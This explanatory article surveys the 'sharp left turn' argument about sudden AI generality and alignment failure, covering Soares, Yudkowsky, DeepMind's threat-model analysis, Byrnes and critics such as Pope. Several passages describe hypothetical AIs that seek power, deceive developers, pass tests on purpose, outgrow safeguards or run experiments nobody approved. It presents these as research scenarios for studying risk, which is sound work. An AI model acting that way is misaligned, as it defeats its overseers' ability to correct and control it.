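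### The comparison with seed AI

In a note attached to the OpenMind story, Soares imagines a reader asking whether the turn is just another name for recursive self-improvement. He answers, "I'm not talking about recursive self-improvement". He says that recursive self-improvement could happen and is "one way to take a sharp left turn", but he is talking about "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack.

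| | Seed AI | Sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The AI's own design, in one version after another | How far the AI's abilities reach beyond its training, and whether earlier safeguards still work |
| What drives the change | Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next | Training on many tasks leads to general methods of reasoning; learning after training may add more |
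| Must the AI understand its own design? | Yes, well enough to improve it | No; humans became general without understanding their brains |
| What evidence counts | How much each improvement speeds up the next | The human precedent, and the behaviour of systems that become competent in untrained fields |
| Where a developer could intervene | Before the AI starts rewriting itself, by setting its goal and controlling its access to its own code and hardware | Before the turn, with a method that keeps the AI aligned through it, or afterwards if the AI can still be corrected |

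The accounts give different causes for much the same outcome. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected rapid self-improvement to cause a sudden and extreme change in an AI's values. Soares also expects such a change but attributes it to generality. He can do so because the arguments about the free parameter and instrumental incentives concern what a very capable system would do, however it became capable.

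A developer that forbids an AI to modify its own code makes a seed AI much less likely, but does little to prevent a left turn, which could happen during an ordinary training run.

### What would change Soares's mind

Soares anticipates the charge that nothing could prove him wrong. He names in advance some results that would not change his mind, such as a model's success on moral questions, so that nobody can later accuse him of ignoring them. He says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind. So might AI systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, although he can't define those thresholds and hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would convince him he was wrong, but too late to be useful.

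He can reasonably refuse to be reassured by good test results if he expected them all along. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is right, and good results on alignment tests are 90 percent likely if he is right and 95 percent likely if he is wrong. One good result should then lower that person's estimate only to about 49 percent. Ten independent good results would lower it to about 37 percent, but ten tests of the same kind of system, all carried out before the turn, are far from independent.

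An AI that mastered several fields far outside its training and still let its operators correct it would contradict the theory. But Soares doesn't say how many fields, or how much mastery, would count, so a defender can always say that a well-behaved system is not yet general enough.

Soares predicts that alignment will fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leap forward. In his list, Yudkowsky says that humans broke with the aims of natural selection only long after they became generally intelligent. He puts their takeoff at 50,000 years, with farming starting some 40,000 years in and the break coming with a later burst of new technology. If AI followed that pattern, a system could become general, behave well for a long time, and still fail later, perhaps when new technology gave it options it had not had before. Good behaviour soon after a system became general would then count against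 Soares's version much more than against Yudkowsky's.

Critics who call the argument unfalsifiable are therefore wrong in principle but partly right in practice. Soares concedes much of this, saying that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is already available. He calls this an inconvenient property of his model. He could have reduced the problem by naming a capability in advance, such as designing a working drug by methods absent from a system's training, and saying how much he would change his mind if a system with that capability still accepted shutdown.

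### The 2025 restatement and Collier's objection

On the companion site to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds and take off. They admit that nobody knows where the thresholds are. The decisive change in humans may have been better communication, a grasp of abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough before they could work together. They acknowledge that language and science, which transformed human life, might not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

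They suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross the threshold, by analogy with the difference between chimpanzee and human brains. In a note they point out how fast AI models grow. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. This 1,200-fold increase is also a reason to doubt the suggestion, because it amounts to more than five successive three- or fourfold enlargements and no takeover followed. The authors allow for this, saying that crossing the threshold may instead take a new design and a decade of research.

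Soares and Yudkowsky think it decently likely that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent with unprecedented speed. But their argument for disaster requires only that AIs eventually surpass people, and doesn't depend on this or any other kind of jump.

Collier thinks Soares and Yudkowsky can't easily give up the claim of a sudden jump in capability. A large part of their case that alignment will fail is that, as they write in the book, "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She argues that if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, developers will have more than one shot, since they can learn from each generation of systems. She adds that there has been plenty of time to study AIs between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected AI to cross almost at once. Their certainty also leads them to propose making it illegal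 to own more than eight of the most powerful 2024 graphics chips without international monitoring, at a time when the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

Yudkowsky's list contains the best reply to her, and it doesn't depend on a jump in ability. He uses "one shot" to mean the first time an AI is able to kill everyone, since nobody could learn from that failure and try again. There is still a first time if ability increases smoothly. Suppose a bookkeeper's skill and responsibilities grow a little every month. There is still a first day when she could empty the firm's account and leave the country, and her employer has never seen how she behaves when she has that opportunity. The book's takeover story fits this reading, since its AI, Sable, considers improving itself but decides it can't do so yet because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

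The reply supports the "one shot" claim but not the claim that failure is nearly certain. An employer who has watched the bookkeeper handle steadily larger sums has learned something about how she will handle the largest, and learns more if the steps are small. Failure is nearly certain only if such lessons are almost worthless, and a sudden jump is the clearest reason they would be. Collier is right that the book needs either a jump or some other argument for this. In 2022 Soares wrote of a "very large chance" that AGI would kill everyone. The book goes further, and even *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a published reply to her review, describes it as predicting extinction "with very high confidence". Yudkowsky also argues that an AI capable of deception could pass every smaller test on purpose. That would make the lessons misleading even without a jump, but only if the AI became a skilled deceiver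 before its developers learned to catch it.

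## The argument's separate claims and the ways a jump could happen

In August 2022, two months after Soares posted his essay, four researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published an analysis of its threat model, meaning its account of how the harm would come about. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, found three main claims in it and two optional ones that would increase the danger:

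- Claim 1: an AI system's capabilities generalize far, so that it performs well in many fields without any training specific to them.
- Claim 1a (optional): the capabilities generalize in all these fields at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete transition, not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
- Claim 3: people can't step in to prevent the transition or to align the system as it happens.

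The argument depends on claim 1 because nobody is going to train an AI to take power from humanity. A system that was good at this would have to get the skill from training on other things. Claim 3 could come true in two ways. People might miss the transition because it is too quick or they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it but fail to find a working method in time.

### Which claims each conclusion needs

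Suppose a model becomes far better than any person at writing software in 2030, at persuasion in 2032 and at biology in 2035. This fits claim 1 but not claim 1a. Its developers could watch how its behaviour changes when one ability outgrows its training, and they would have years before the next one did. Now suppose all three abilities develop together over twelve months in 2030. Claim 1a holds but claim 1b doesn't, so the developers would have intermediate systems to study, though not for long.

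A generality threshold therefore requires claims 1 and 1a and a fast rise, which could be either a steep continuous curve or a discrete step. Soares's sharp left turn also requires claim 2. An AI takeover requires claims 1 and 3 and some failure of alignment, but neither of the optional claims. The optional claims matter because, if true, they leave people less time to react, which makes claim 3 more likely. None of the five claims covers whether the system could overpower rival AIs and governments, although Soares assumes that it could.

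*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the danger of smooth progress in terms of two speeds:

dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt

C_AI and C_control are the capabilities of AI systems and of the safeguards, measured on the same scale. If the safeguards start 6 units ahead and gain 8 units a year while AI gains 10, AI overtakes them after three years without any jump. The paper adds that a difference in speed does not by itself show that the gap will grow large or that control will fail. In practice, nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the inequality makes the claim precise but doesn't test it.

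### What DeepMind's researchers made of the claims

Krakovna's group took its supporting arguments from four items in Yudkowsky's list. Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* the same day as the breakdown, reporting what eight team members thought of that list. Three of the four items were among those the team disagreed about most: that gains in different abilities happen together, that general intelligence has a simple core while alignment has none, and that the world can't just decide not to build AGI.

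The team mostly agreed with the fourth claim, that accepting correction goes against the nature of a system that chooses actions by their consequences. But one member rejected what they took to be Yudkowsky's further view, that every system tends to become purely of this kind. Another expected fast gains but noted that "fast need not imply discontinuous", and so accepted rapid progress without accepting claim 1b. In a comment on a different item, a member wrote that the sharp left turn "doesn't seem that likely to me". These are the opinions of eight unnamed people at one company, who often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it.

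In November 2022 a larger group that included Krakovna, Zac Kenton and Rohin Shah looked for a threat model that all its members found plausible. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), they asked what the most likely cause would be if misaligned AI did bring about an existential catastrophe. They settled on a scenario that does not require a sudden jump. Developers scale up existing models, trained partly on human ratings, with few further fundamental innovations. The resulting system learns to plan towards a goal that its developers did not intend, seeks power, and deceives them about it. Important people fail to understand the warning signs.

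Krakovna later reviewed her post on the sharp left turn and still endorsed its breakdown of the argument into claims. She saw the sharp left turn as a special case of the shared threat model, which keeps claims 1 and 3 but drops claims 1a and 1b and the strong form of claim 2. She thought the shared model probably still relied on a weaker form of claim 2.

The two forms differ in why a safeguard fails. Suppose developers have a tool that examines a network's internal workings for signs of deceptive reasoning. In the strong form, the new system reasons in a way that no such tool could detect, so the developers need a different kind of method. In the weak form, the method is sound, but the tool isn't yet good enough and misses the case that matters. More work on the same tool could solve the problem, and Krakovna expected most failures to be of this sort. Her view keeps the danger but drops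 much of what is distinctive in Soares's argument.

In the companion *Threat Model Literature Review*, the DeepMind researchers also objected that Soares offered little direct argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and relied heavily on the comparison with humans. They saw little evidence of sharp turns in machine learning. Even in grokking, where a network that has only memorized its training examples suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly, the internal structure responsible arguably develops gradually. They conceded that Soares's model doesn't predict that such evidence would appear before a sharp turn, so its absence counts only weakly against it.

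### Gaining ability with unchanged weights

Krakovna and colleagues also listed ways the jump might happen. Most develop Soares's idea that an AI could gain abilities as it runs, outside its training process. None requires an AI to rewrite its own code, and several don't change its weights either.

One way a jump could happen is that the system finds a way of learning that outpaces gradient descent. Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule its operating theatres. The model keeps a file of what it learns, such as that one surgeon's operations usually run forty minutes over, and reads the file every morning. The developers retrain the model twice a year, but the file grows every day. After some months, more of the model's skill at this job may come from the file than from its training. A model could also try out a thousand versions of its own instructions and keep the one that works best.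 Christiano suggested further routes of this kind, such as a system that assigns parts of its problem to other AIs.

A model that chooses its own instructions comes close to recursive self-improvement. Its code and weights stay the same, but if better instructions help it write still better ones, it has the same kind of feedback loop as a seed AI. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the instructions are part of the system's design. The distinction Soares draws is clearer for an AI that learns about the world than for one that learns how to think.

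Memory alone could also cause a jump. If developers give a system a place to store information, its knowledge could grow until, at some critical point, it can do things it couldn't do before. An assistant in a laboratory might learn over several months which supplier doesn't check orders, where the staff keep dangerous samples and how to book the robots overnight. Each fact is harmless by itself, but together they would let the assistant run an experiment nobody had approved. Safety tests in its first week would not have detected this ability, because the assistant hadn't yet learned those facts.

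A ban on stored notes might not prevent this, because a model that writes comments in a company's software and reads the same software a month later is using its own output as memory. But people can read, search and delete notes in plain language, which they can't do with weights. This kind of learning therefore makes claim 1 more plausible and claim 3 less plausible, at least while there are few enough notes for people to check.

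The last way a jump could happen with unchanged weights is for an input to show the model a faster way to think. A pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time needs 999 additions. If someone shows her that the answer is 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2, she needs three steps, and with the same brain she can solve in a minute what used to take an afternoon. Krakovna's group imagines a model that suddenly does a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth. A safeguard that relied on the model doing only a day's worth of planning would stop working.

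### A general method that training discovers

Gradient descent might also find the general ability. Suppose a network trained on fifty board games at first learns separate tricks for each, so it needs thousands of practice matches to learn a fifty-first. With further training, gradient descent may replace the tricks with a general procedure for learning, such as working out the rules, guessing at a strategy and keeping whatever wins. The network might then learn a new game in ten matches, and perhaps also learn tasks that aren't games.

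In this case, the developers' training program changes the weights, and the AI has no part in designing the result. Once gradient descent has found the procedure, the released model can use it with its weights fixed.

Krakovna and colleagues presented all of this as work in progress and didn't estimate how likely each mechanism was. The mechanisms are ways an AI's abilities could extend beyond its training, but there is no demonstration that any of them would extend those abilities far enough to be dangerous. Steven Byrnes later built a more definite account on one of these ideas, an AI that keeps learning on its own.

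### Capability overhang

The mechanisms so far could all work gradually. The DeepMind group proposed that a rapid transition could come from a capability overhang, in which a system's abilities improve steadily but one missing skill limits their use. When the system gains that skill, the abilities it already had become useful all at once.

Suppose a system completes a project only if it gets six parts right, and its chance on each part is independent of the others. It has an 80 percent chance on each of the first five but only 2 percent on the sixth, so its chance of completing the project is 0.80⁵ × 0.02, or about 0.7 percent. A year later, the first five chances have risen to 95 percent and the sixth has not changed. The system still completes the project only about 1.5 percent of the time, so an observer who looks only at finished projects sees almost no progress. If the sixth chance then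 rises to 95 percent as well, the system completes the project about 74 percent of the time.

The missing skill could be situational awareness, a system's understanding that it is an AI and of how its developers train and use it. This understanding lets a system include its own circumstances in its plans. The missing skill could also be a better way of learning from poor data. Sometimes a system needs only the right input and no new skill. A language model that sorts customs forms badly may sort them well once the user includes three correctly sorted examples, although its weights haven't changed. Such a jump happens without gradient descent, so an alignment method that works by adjusting the weights cannot act during it.

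An overhang should be easier to anticipate than the other mechanisms. Developers who test the six parts separately would see five of them improving and could ask what would happen if the sixth caught up. These tests protect them only if they know what the parts are, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there could be a dozen candidates for the missing part.

### The arithmetic of a nuclear pile

The fission comparison, in which a little more uranium tips a pile into runaway growth, gives an abrupt effect from a smooth cause without any missing piece. Let the multiplication factor, k, be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and other material. If k is below 1, a chain that starts from a single fission has on average this many in total:

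1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

| Multiplication factor | Fissions per generation after 1,000 generations | Total fissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | practically none | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 | about 2.1 million so far, and still growing |

A 10 percent increase, from 0.90 to 0.99, makes the total ten times larger. The next 2 percent removes the limit altogether, even though the uranium behaves just as it did before.

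Enrico Fermi ran the first artificial nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, at a multiplication factor of only 1.0006. At that rate the number of fissions doubles about every 1,155 generations, whereas at 1.02 it doubles every 35. The difference in time is greater still, because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium appear late, some by many seconds. At 1.0006 the chain reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for people to control, but at 1.02 it doesn't need them. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an unforeseen effect that pushes the factor up to 1.02 before anyone can drop in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they write that part of Chicago would now be an exclusion zone.

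The same arithmetic applies to an AI with fixed weights that learns from its own notes. If each lesson leads on average to 0.90 further lessons, then one lesson from a human teacher produces ten in all and the learning stops. If each leads to 1.01 further lessons, the learning never stops. The numbers would be the same if each lesson were an improvement to the AI's own code, so the comparison can't help anyone choose between sudden generality and recursive self-improvement as explanations. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains the comparison as a chain reaction of recursive self-improvement and names Yudkowsky among those who use it.

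A chain reaction can die out even if k, the average number of further events each event causes, starts above 1. Suppose k starts at 1.01 but falls by 0.0001 with each generation because the easy lessons run out. A chain that begins with one event then peaks after about a hundred generations, at only 1.65 events per generation, and dies away. In a nuclear pile, neutrons don't add uranium, so k depends mainly on what the engineers do. In AI, each gain in ability could itself raise or lower k, and Yudkowsky's question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment is about this effect. Nobody has measured k for either sudden generality or recursive self-improvement. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to find out whether the chain consists of knowledge the system gains as it runs or changes to its design.

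## Byrnes's version: AI that keeps learning on its own

Soares expected an AI to gain much of its ability as it runs, outside the training its developers control, but he said little about how this would work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, makes this kind of learning central to the argument. His January 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, keeps the idea of a sharp left turn but drops evolution as the model for it. For him, the turn is the point at which AI becomes capable of autonomous learning, the ability to keep gaining new, lasting knowledge without outside teachers or new training data supplied by them.

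### Mathematicians in a locked building

A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had told them anything new. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero also improves the longer it trains, but it has a built-in simulator that recognizes checkmate, so the result of each game is certain. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof, can provide the same certainty in mathematics, and developers already train AIs with them.

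People, however, built modern mathematics without proof assistants. They relied on their sense of whether an idea was plausible and fit with everything else they knew, which Byrnes calls discernment. Discernment matters because no program can check a legal argument, a military strategy or a business plan the way Lean checks a proof.

Byrnes thinks progress of this kind requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating new ideas on top of them without limit. Science does all three, and so does evolution, which produces variations, keeps those that work and builds on them. An AI that only generates ideas can still be very useful, but a person has to select the good ones and build on them.

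Selection matters so much because each new idea builds on the one before. Suppose 60 percent of a researcher's new ideas are right. The chance that ten in a row are right is about 0.6 percent. If the researcher keeps every right idea and catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, about 94 percent of the surviving ideas are right, and the chance of ten right in a row rises to 52 percent. If the researcher learns to catch 99 percent of the wrong ones, that chance rises to 94 percent. Byrnes stresses that people's discernment improves like this even when nobody gives them the answers.

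He accepted that language models have some discernment, since a chatbot can often tell whether an idea is plausible. But he said that the models available in January 2025 did not accumulate the results of selecting good ideas over bad ones. A scientist who finds that one of her beliefs is mistaken drops it for good, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. A model can correct a mistake within a conversation, but its weights stay the same.

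### Evidence and discernment

People can select ideas by testing them against new evidence or by thinking about whether they make sense, and most research uses both methods. Natural selection works only through testing, while mathematicians without proof assistants rely on thinking alone.

Quintin Pope, a critic who attributes the human jump in capability to culture, suggested that an AI might improve very quickly if it ran its own fast cycle of biological experiments. Byrnes takes this to imply that people could tell how far an AI had advanced by counting its experiments and training runs. He rejects that idea because progress also depends on discernment, which he compares to an engine and steering wheel, with evidence as the fuel. Some scientists have made far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and published papers already contain a lot of data that nobody has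 analysed well.

Byrnes also imagines a cynic who says that fields with little hard evidence, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He sees some truth in this but says his argument doesn't depend on the mixture, as long as an AI has all three ingredients. The mixture does affect the speed of progress. If a laboratory can test one compound a week, testing a thousand takes about nineteen years. A chemist with good discernment might narrow the list to twenty and finish in five months, but she still has to wait a week for each result.

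### The same brains, from stone tools to nuclear weapons

In the discussion under the review, one commenter thought Byrnes was talking about AIs that do AI research. Byrnes replied that this was a misunderstanding. He compared the human genome to the code a developer writes to train a network. In this comparison, an AI that builds better AIs would be like early humans making their descendants more intelligent through selective breeding or biotechnology. Humans did not do this, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with brains much the same as those of 100,000 years ago.

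They also didn't have bigger brains, the equivalent of more computing power, and nobody from outside gave them better training data. Language models, by contrast, had improved because people gave them more layers, more data and better training methods. Byrnes therefore treats autonomous learning as a way for AI to improve that is separate from scaling and automated AI research.

Byrnes separates the sharp left turn from recursive self-improvement more clearly than Soares did. Human history shows that a learner can go very far without redesigning itself, but not that it will get there quickly, because people took 100,000 years. An AI that repeated the whole process a hundred times faster would still need a thousand years. Expecting a change within a few years also requires assuming that the AI starts from what people already know, or that many copies work at once and share what they learn.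 Both assumptions are reasonable for software, but they come from facts about computers and not from human history.

### The story of Ev

Soares compared natural selection with gradient descent. Byrnes agrees with Pope that the two are too different for detailed lessons to carry over, so he replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, a clever but not all-knowing demigod.

Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on as many genes as possible. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. They dislike pain, so that they avoid injury, and they enjoy sweet food, especially when hungry. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments, and leaves. In 2025 she comes back to see how they are doing.

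She finds them eating ice cream, taking hormonal birth control and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Some take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them. Her people never wanted to spread their genes for its own sake, or they would now bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. This mattered little when she tested them in Africa, where following their drives usually had the effect she wanted, but it mattered much more once they had invented new ways to satisfy or weaken those drives.

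| In the human case | In Soares's comparison | In Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped people's brains | Natural selection, which resembles gradient descent | Ev, who resembles programmers writing a learning algorithm and its rewards |
| Learning within a lifetime | What an AI learns as it runs | An AI's training, which never quite stops |
| The long period of invention | The AI's sudden gain in ability | AIs working things out without close supervision |

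The story answers the common objection that evolution is a poor comparison because natural selection had no foresight and human developers do. Ev has foresight and tests her design, but her people still surprise her because they create situations that did not exist when she tested them. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Other animals might surprise Ev too, but usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years would surprise her even more, so he doesn't think the change was a single step from having no science to having some.

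If people replaced their DNA with some sturdier molecule, Ev might consider it a success or a disaster, depending on which goal the reader gives her. Byrnes regards such questions as pointless, since Ev is fictional. The story therefore supports the claim that developers will be surprised, but not the claim that the surprise will be fatal. One commenter pointed out that a lot of Ev's design survived, since people still avoid injury even though the dangers now include car accidents. The commenter expected developers to train almost any AI very strongly not to kill humans.

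Ev also leaves her people alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their AIs. Byrnes agrees that this difference matters a lot, but he doubts that people will be able to follow what the AIs are doing once the AIs run the whole process of discovery themselves. He also has little faith in tests before release, because he says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the far future.

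### How sharp a turn

In January 2025 Byrnes thought that the change could come in one training run with a better algorithm, but that it would probably be "more gradual than literally a single run". He guessed that the transition would take perhaps a couple of years, and expected people to waste that time. He also said that it "hasn't even started". If he was right, developers could learn very little from the good behaviour of existing models about what would happen during the transition.

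In June 2025, Byrnes published a pair of posts about sudden takeoff ("foom") and human extinction ("doom"), in which he expected a faster change than before. He estimated that AI of the new kind would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years, with zero possible because a single training run might cover the whole distance. He guessed that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about thirty person-years of research. He also expected the hardware to be cheap, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. He thought this kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

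Byrnes bases these figures on his view that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, which nobody has yet worked out and which would be far more efficient than a language model's. The brain shows that some such algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers will need so little work and hardware to turn an early version into a superintelligence. Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses.

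He had also become more certain about the limits of language models. In January he had left open that they might soon acquire all three ingredients, although he didn't see how more scaling would give them the last two. In June he said that they would never reach superintelligence. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) gives his probability of doom as 90 percent and reports his view that language models will level off.

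Byrnes thinks the takeoff would be sharp even without recursive self-improvement, which would only shorten the last part of it. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much emphasis on AI's ability to do AI research. Byrnes agrees that AI will become excellent at it, through a general competence that extends to every other field, but he argues that the critical part of the takeoff will be over by then. Somebody still has to discover the new algorithm, though. Byrnes doubts that language models will do it by themselves, and says he is not sure it would matter to him if they did. It would matter for choosing between sudden generality and recursive self-improvement as explanations, because automated AI research would then have caused the turn.

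The June posts give more reason for hope in one respect than the evolution comparison does. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects that people will get to pick an AI's innate drives, and he lists this among the reasons why alignment is "not THAT hard."

### Gradual scaling and detailed specifications

The commenter who raised AI research first gave two reasons for optimism. One was Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so a model 10 percent more accurate would need about 6.7 times as much. If each generation is only slightly better than the last, methods that kept one generation aligned will probably work on the next.

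Byrnes replied that this amounts to saying that there has been no sharp left turn yet, so there won't be one. He is right that the curve describes one way of training and can't be used to predict what happens when developers adopt another. But he guesses that the transition would last a couple of years, which would allow some of the experience the commenter was hoping for. After a few exchanges, the commenter found that the two of them didn't disagree much.

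The other reason was that developers describe what they want in far more detail than Ev did. Her people got a few crude drives, while a language model learns from millions of personal anecdotes, thousands of philosophy books and the decisions of judges. Some developers also give it a written specification of how to behave. Byrnes hopes people can do better than Ev, but he asks whether the resulting motivation would last when the AI keeps changing its ideas and options. He says nobody can find out by studying models that don't yet do this. Besides, knowing in detail what people want is a capability, and doesn't by itself make a model aligned.

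### The 2026 posts

In February 2026, in the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes used the locked building as a test for language models. The test is whether millions of them, sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would produce new science and technology on the scale that humanity has. He thinks today's models couldn't. A model that could would have to update its weights with its own discoveries, and it would need some test of which ones to keep, or its errors would pile up. That test would in effect give it an objective. Over the centuries, the objective would increasingly outweigh the decent behaviour the model had learned from human writing.

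One commenter thought it more than 50 percent likely that AIs would stay nice if developers kept training their character as they learned. Arithmetic supports part of this claim. If the original training counts as one unit and each simulated year adds another, the original makes up only 1 percent of the total after 99 years. But if developers reserve a tenth of every year's training for good character, character training never falls below a tenth of the total. Only an experiment could show whether a tenth would be enough.

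A month later, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argued that imitating people will not teach a model to learn as they do. He proposed training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that it couldn't build on what they teach. When a student reads about matrices for weeks, her brain changes, so she can understand sentences that made no sense to her at first. The model reads every sentence with the same weights, and it has only a fixed number of steps per token it writes to make sense of everything.

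Another commenter replied that the model can write explanations for itself and read them back, which gives it as many steps as necessary. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain explanations, and that the model's own notes would be one more textbook it couldn't understand. The commenter then suggested that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself. Byrnes said nobody has run the experiment that would test his prediction. Someone else mentioned a method from the AI company Sakana that turns a document almost instantly into a small update to a model's weights. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning.

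The same commenter also suggested that AI could automate AI research without learning this deeply. Models already know the relevant mathematics, statistics and programming from training, and many improvements need no new concepts. If so, AI could speed up its own development long before it could invent linear algebra.

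## The critics' case: the human jump had causes that AI training lacks

Byrnes dropped natural selection as a model for AI development but still expected a sharp turn. Quintin Pope and Paul Christiano also consider it a poor model, but they think dropping it leaves much less reason to expect a sudden jump. Pope argues that the human jump happened because humans began to keep learning that earlier generations had been losing. Christiano argues that natural selection had hardly favoured technological ability before humans, whereas AI developers aim for it directly.

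### What each animal learned died with it

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts with the learning that is lost when an animal dies. An octopus may learn over a year or two which crabs are worth attacking and where to hide. It dies around the time its eggs hatch, so its young inherit its genes but nothing it learned. The genes of such a species shift slightly each generation because some animals leave more offspring than others, but almost all of the enormous amount its members learn is lost.

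Humans teach their children, so part of what one generation learns outlives it. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train one network on the output of a better one.

He estimates how much faster culture is than genetic change. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates per second × 31.6 million seconds per year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

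Natural selection updates the species' genes once per generation. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates for each genetic one. Pope rounds this to 100,000.

The arithmetic is right, and the result would still be about 84,000 even if brains learned nothing during eight hours of sleep a night. The weak point is the unit, because one generation of natural selection can change the frequency of many genes across a whole population, while one update to a brain may be trivial. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably more valuable, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale.

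The estimate also implies that culture would keep pace with genes even if people passed on only one part in 1.3 billion of what they learned. Chimpanzees learn some skills from one another, so by the same reasoning their culture should have outpaced their genes long ago, yet they never developed engineering. Something besides the ability to pass on knowledge must have mattered, perhaps how accurately learners copied it.

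According to Pope, ancestral brains improved smoothly, but this made little difference until culture let the results accumulate. This is a capability overhang caused by the lack of culture.

### What AI training wastes

To build the same reserve into AI, developers would have to train many small learners for billions of steps each, make a single small change to their common design, delete them all and start again. Nobody trains AI this way because it would waste nearly all the computing power. Developers spend most of their budget on one large model, so in Pope's view they have already taken the step that gave humans their advantage.

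Pope offers two pieces of evidence. First, OpenAI reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so it could do much of its tuning with little computing power. Pope doubts that all this tuning used as much computing power as the final training run. The second comes from experiments in which an outer process trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner learning than on the outer process, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

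Developers do lose some earlier work, because they usually train each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent as much as the newest one, and if it is threefold, they used 50 percent as much. Perfectly reusing all of that work would help, but the gain would be tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

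Pope's comparison leaves out what models learn after training. A language model can pick up a user's preferences or a new notation during a conversation, but it loses them when the conversation ends. This resembles the octopus's situation more closely than anything in training does. Nobody knows how much of this learning is worth keeping. It may be little, since much of it repeats what the models already knew or matters to only one person. But a system that could keep and combine the useful part would gain something that Pope's calculation omits, and Byrnes's autonomous learning would be one way to do this.

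Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AIs could cause one by doing AI research or by seeking out their own training data, though he expects either jump to be smaller than the human one.

### Landmines as hubcaps

Pope's conclusion is broader than his account of the human jump. He says that if people understand the mechanism behind the jump, and it doesn't apply to AI, they have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration.

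His analogy is a car industry whose prototypes have never caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful models will explode because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. did. But "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can avoid that fault by using ordinary hubcaps. They still have to design safe fuel tanks, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records would mislead them, perhaps into putting armour between the driver and the wheels.

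To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose own training objective doesn't mention human values or goals. (In the human case, the inner learner is the brain, and its objective doesn't mention inclusive genetic fitness.)
2. Give the inner learner roughly billions of times more optimization power than the outer process.
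3. Let it run freely, without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities.

Pope also disputes that a small change in the brain made humans general. He credits science and the wider growth of human knowledge, which gave each generation better "training data" in more fields. If he is right, the human case gives no reason to expect a somewhat larger model to become competent in many fields at once unless its training data also comes to cover them.

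### Natural selection favoured other things

Christiano had already given a different reason for setting the human case aside in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Astral Codex Ten describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of the debate, though he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Even his "slow" takeoff is quick by ordinary standards. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year it takes about 23 years.

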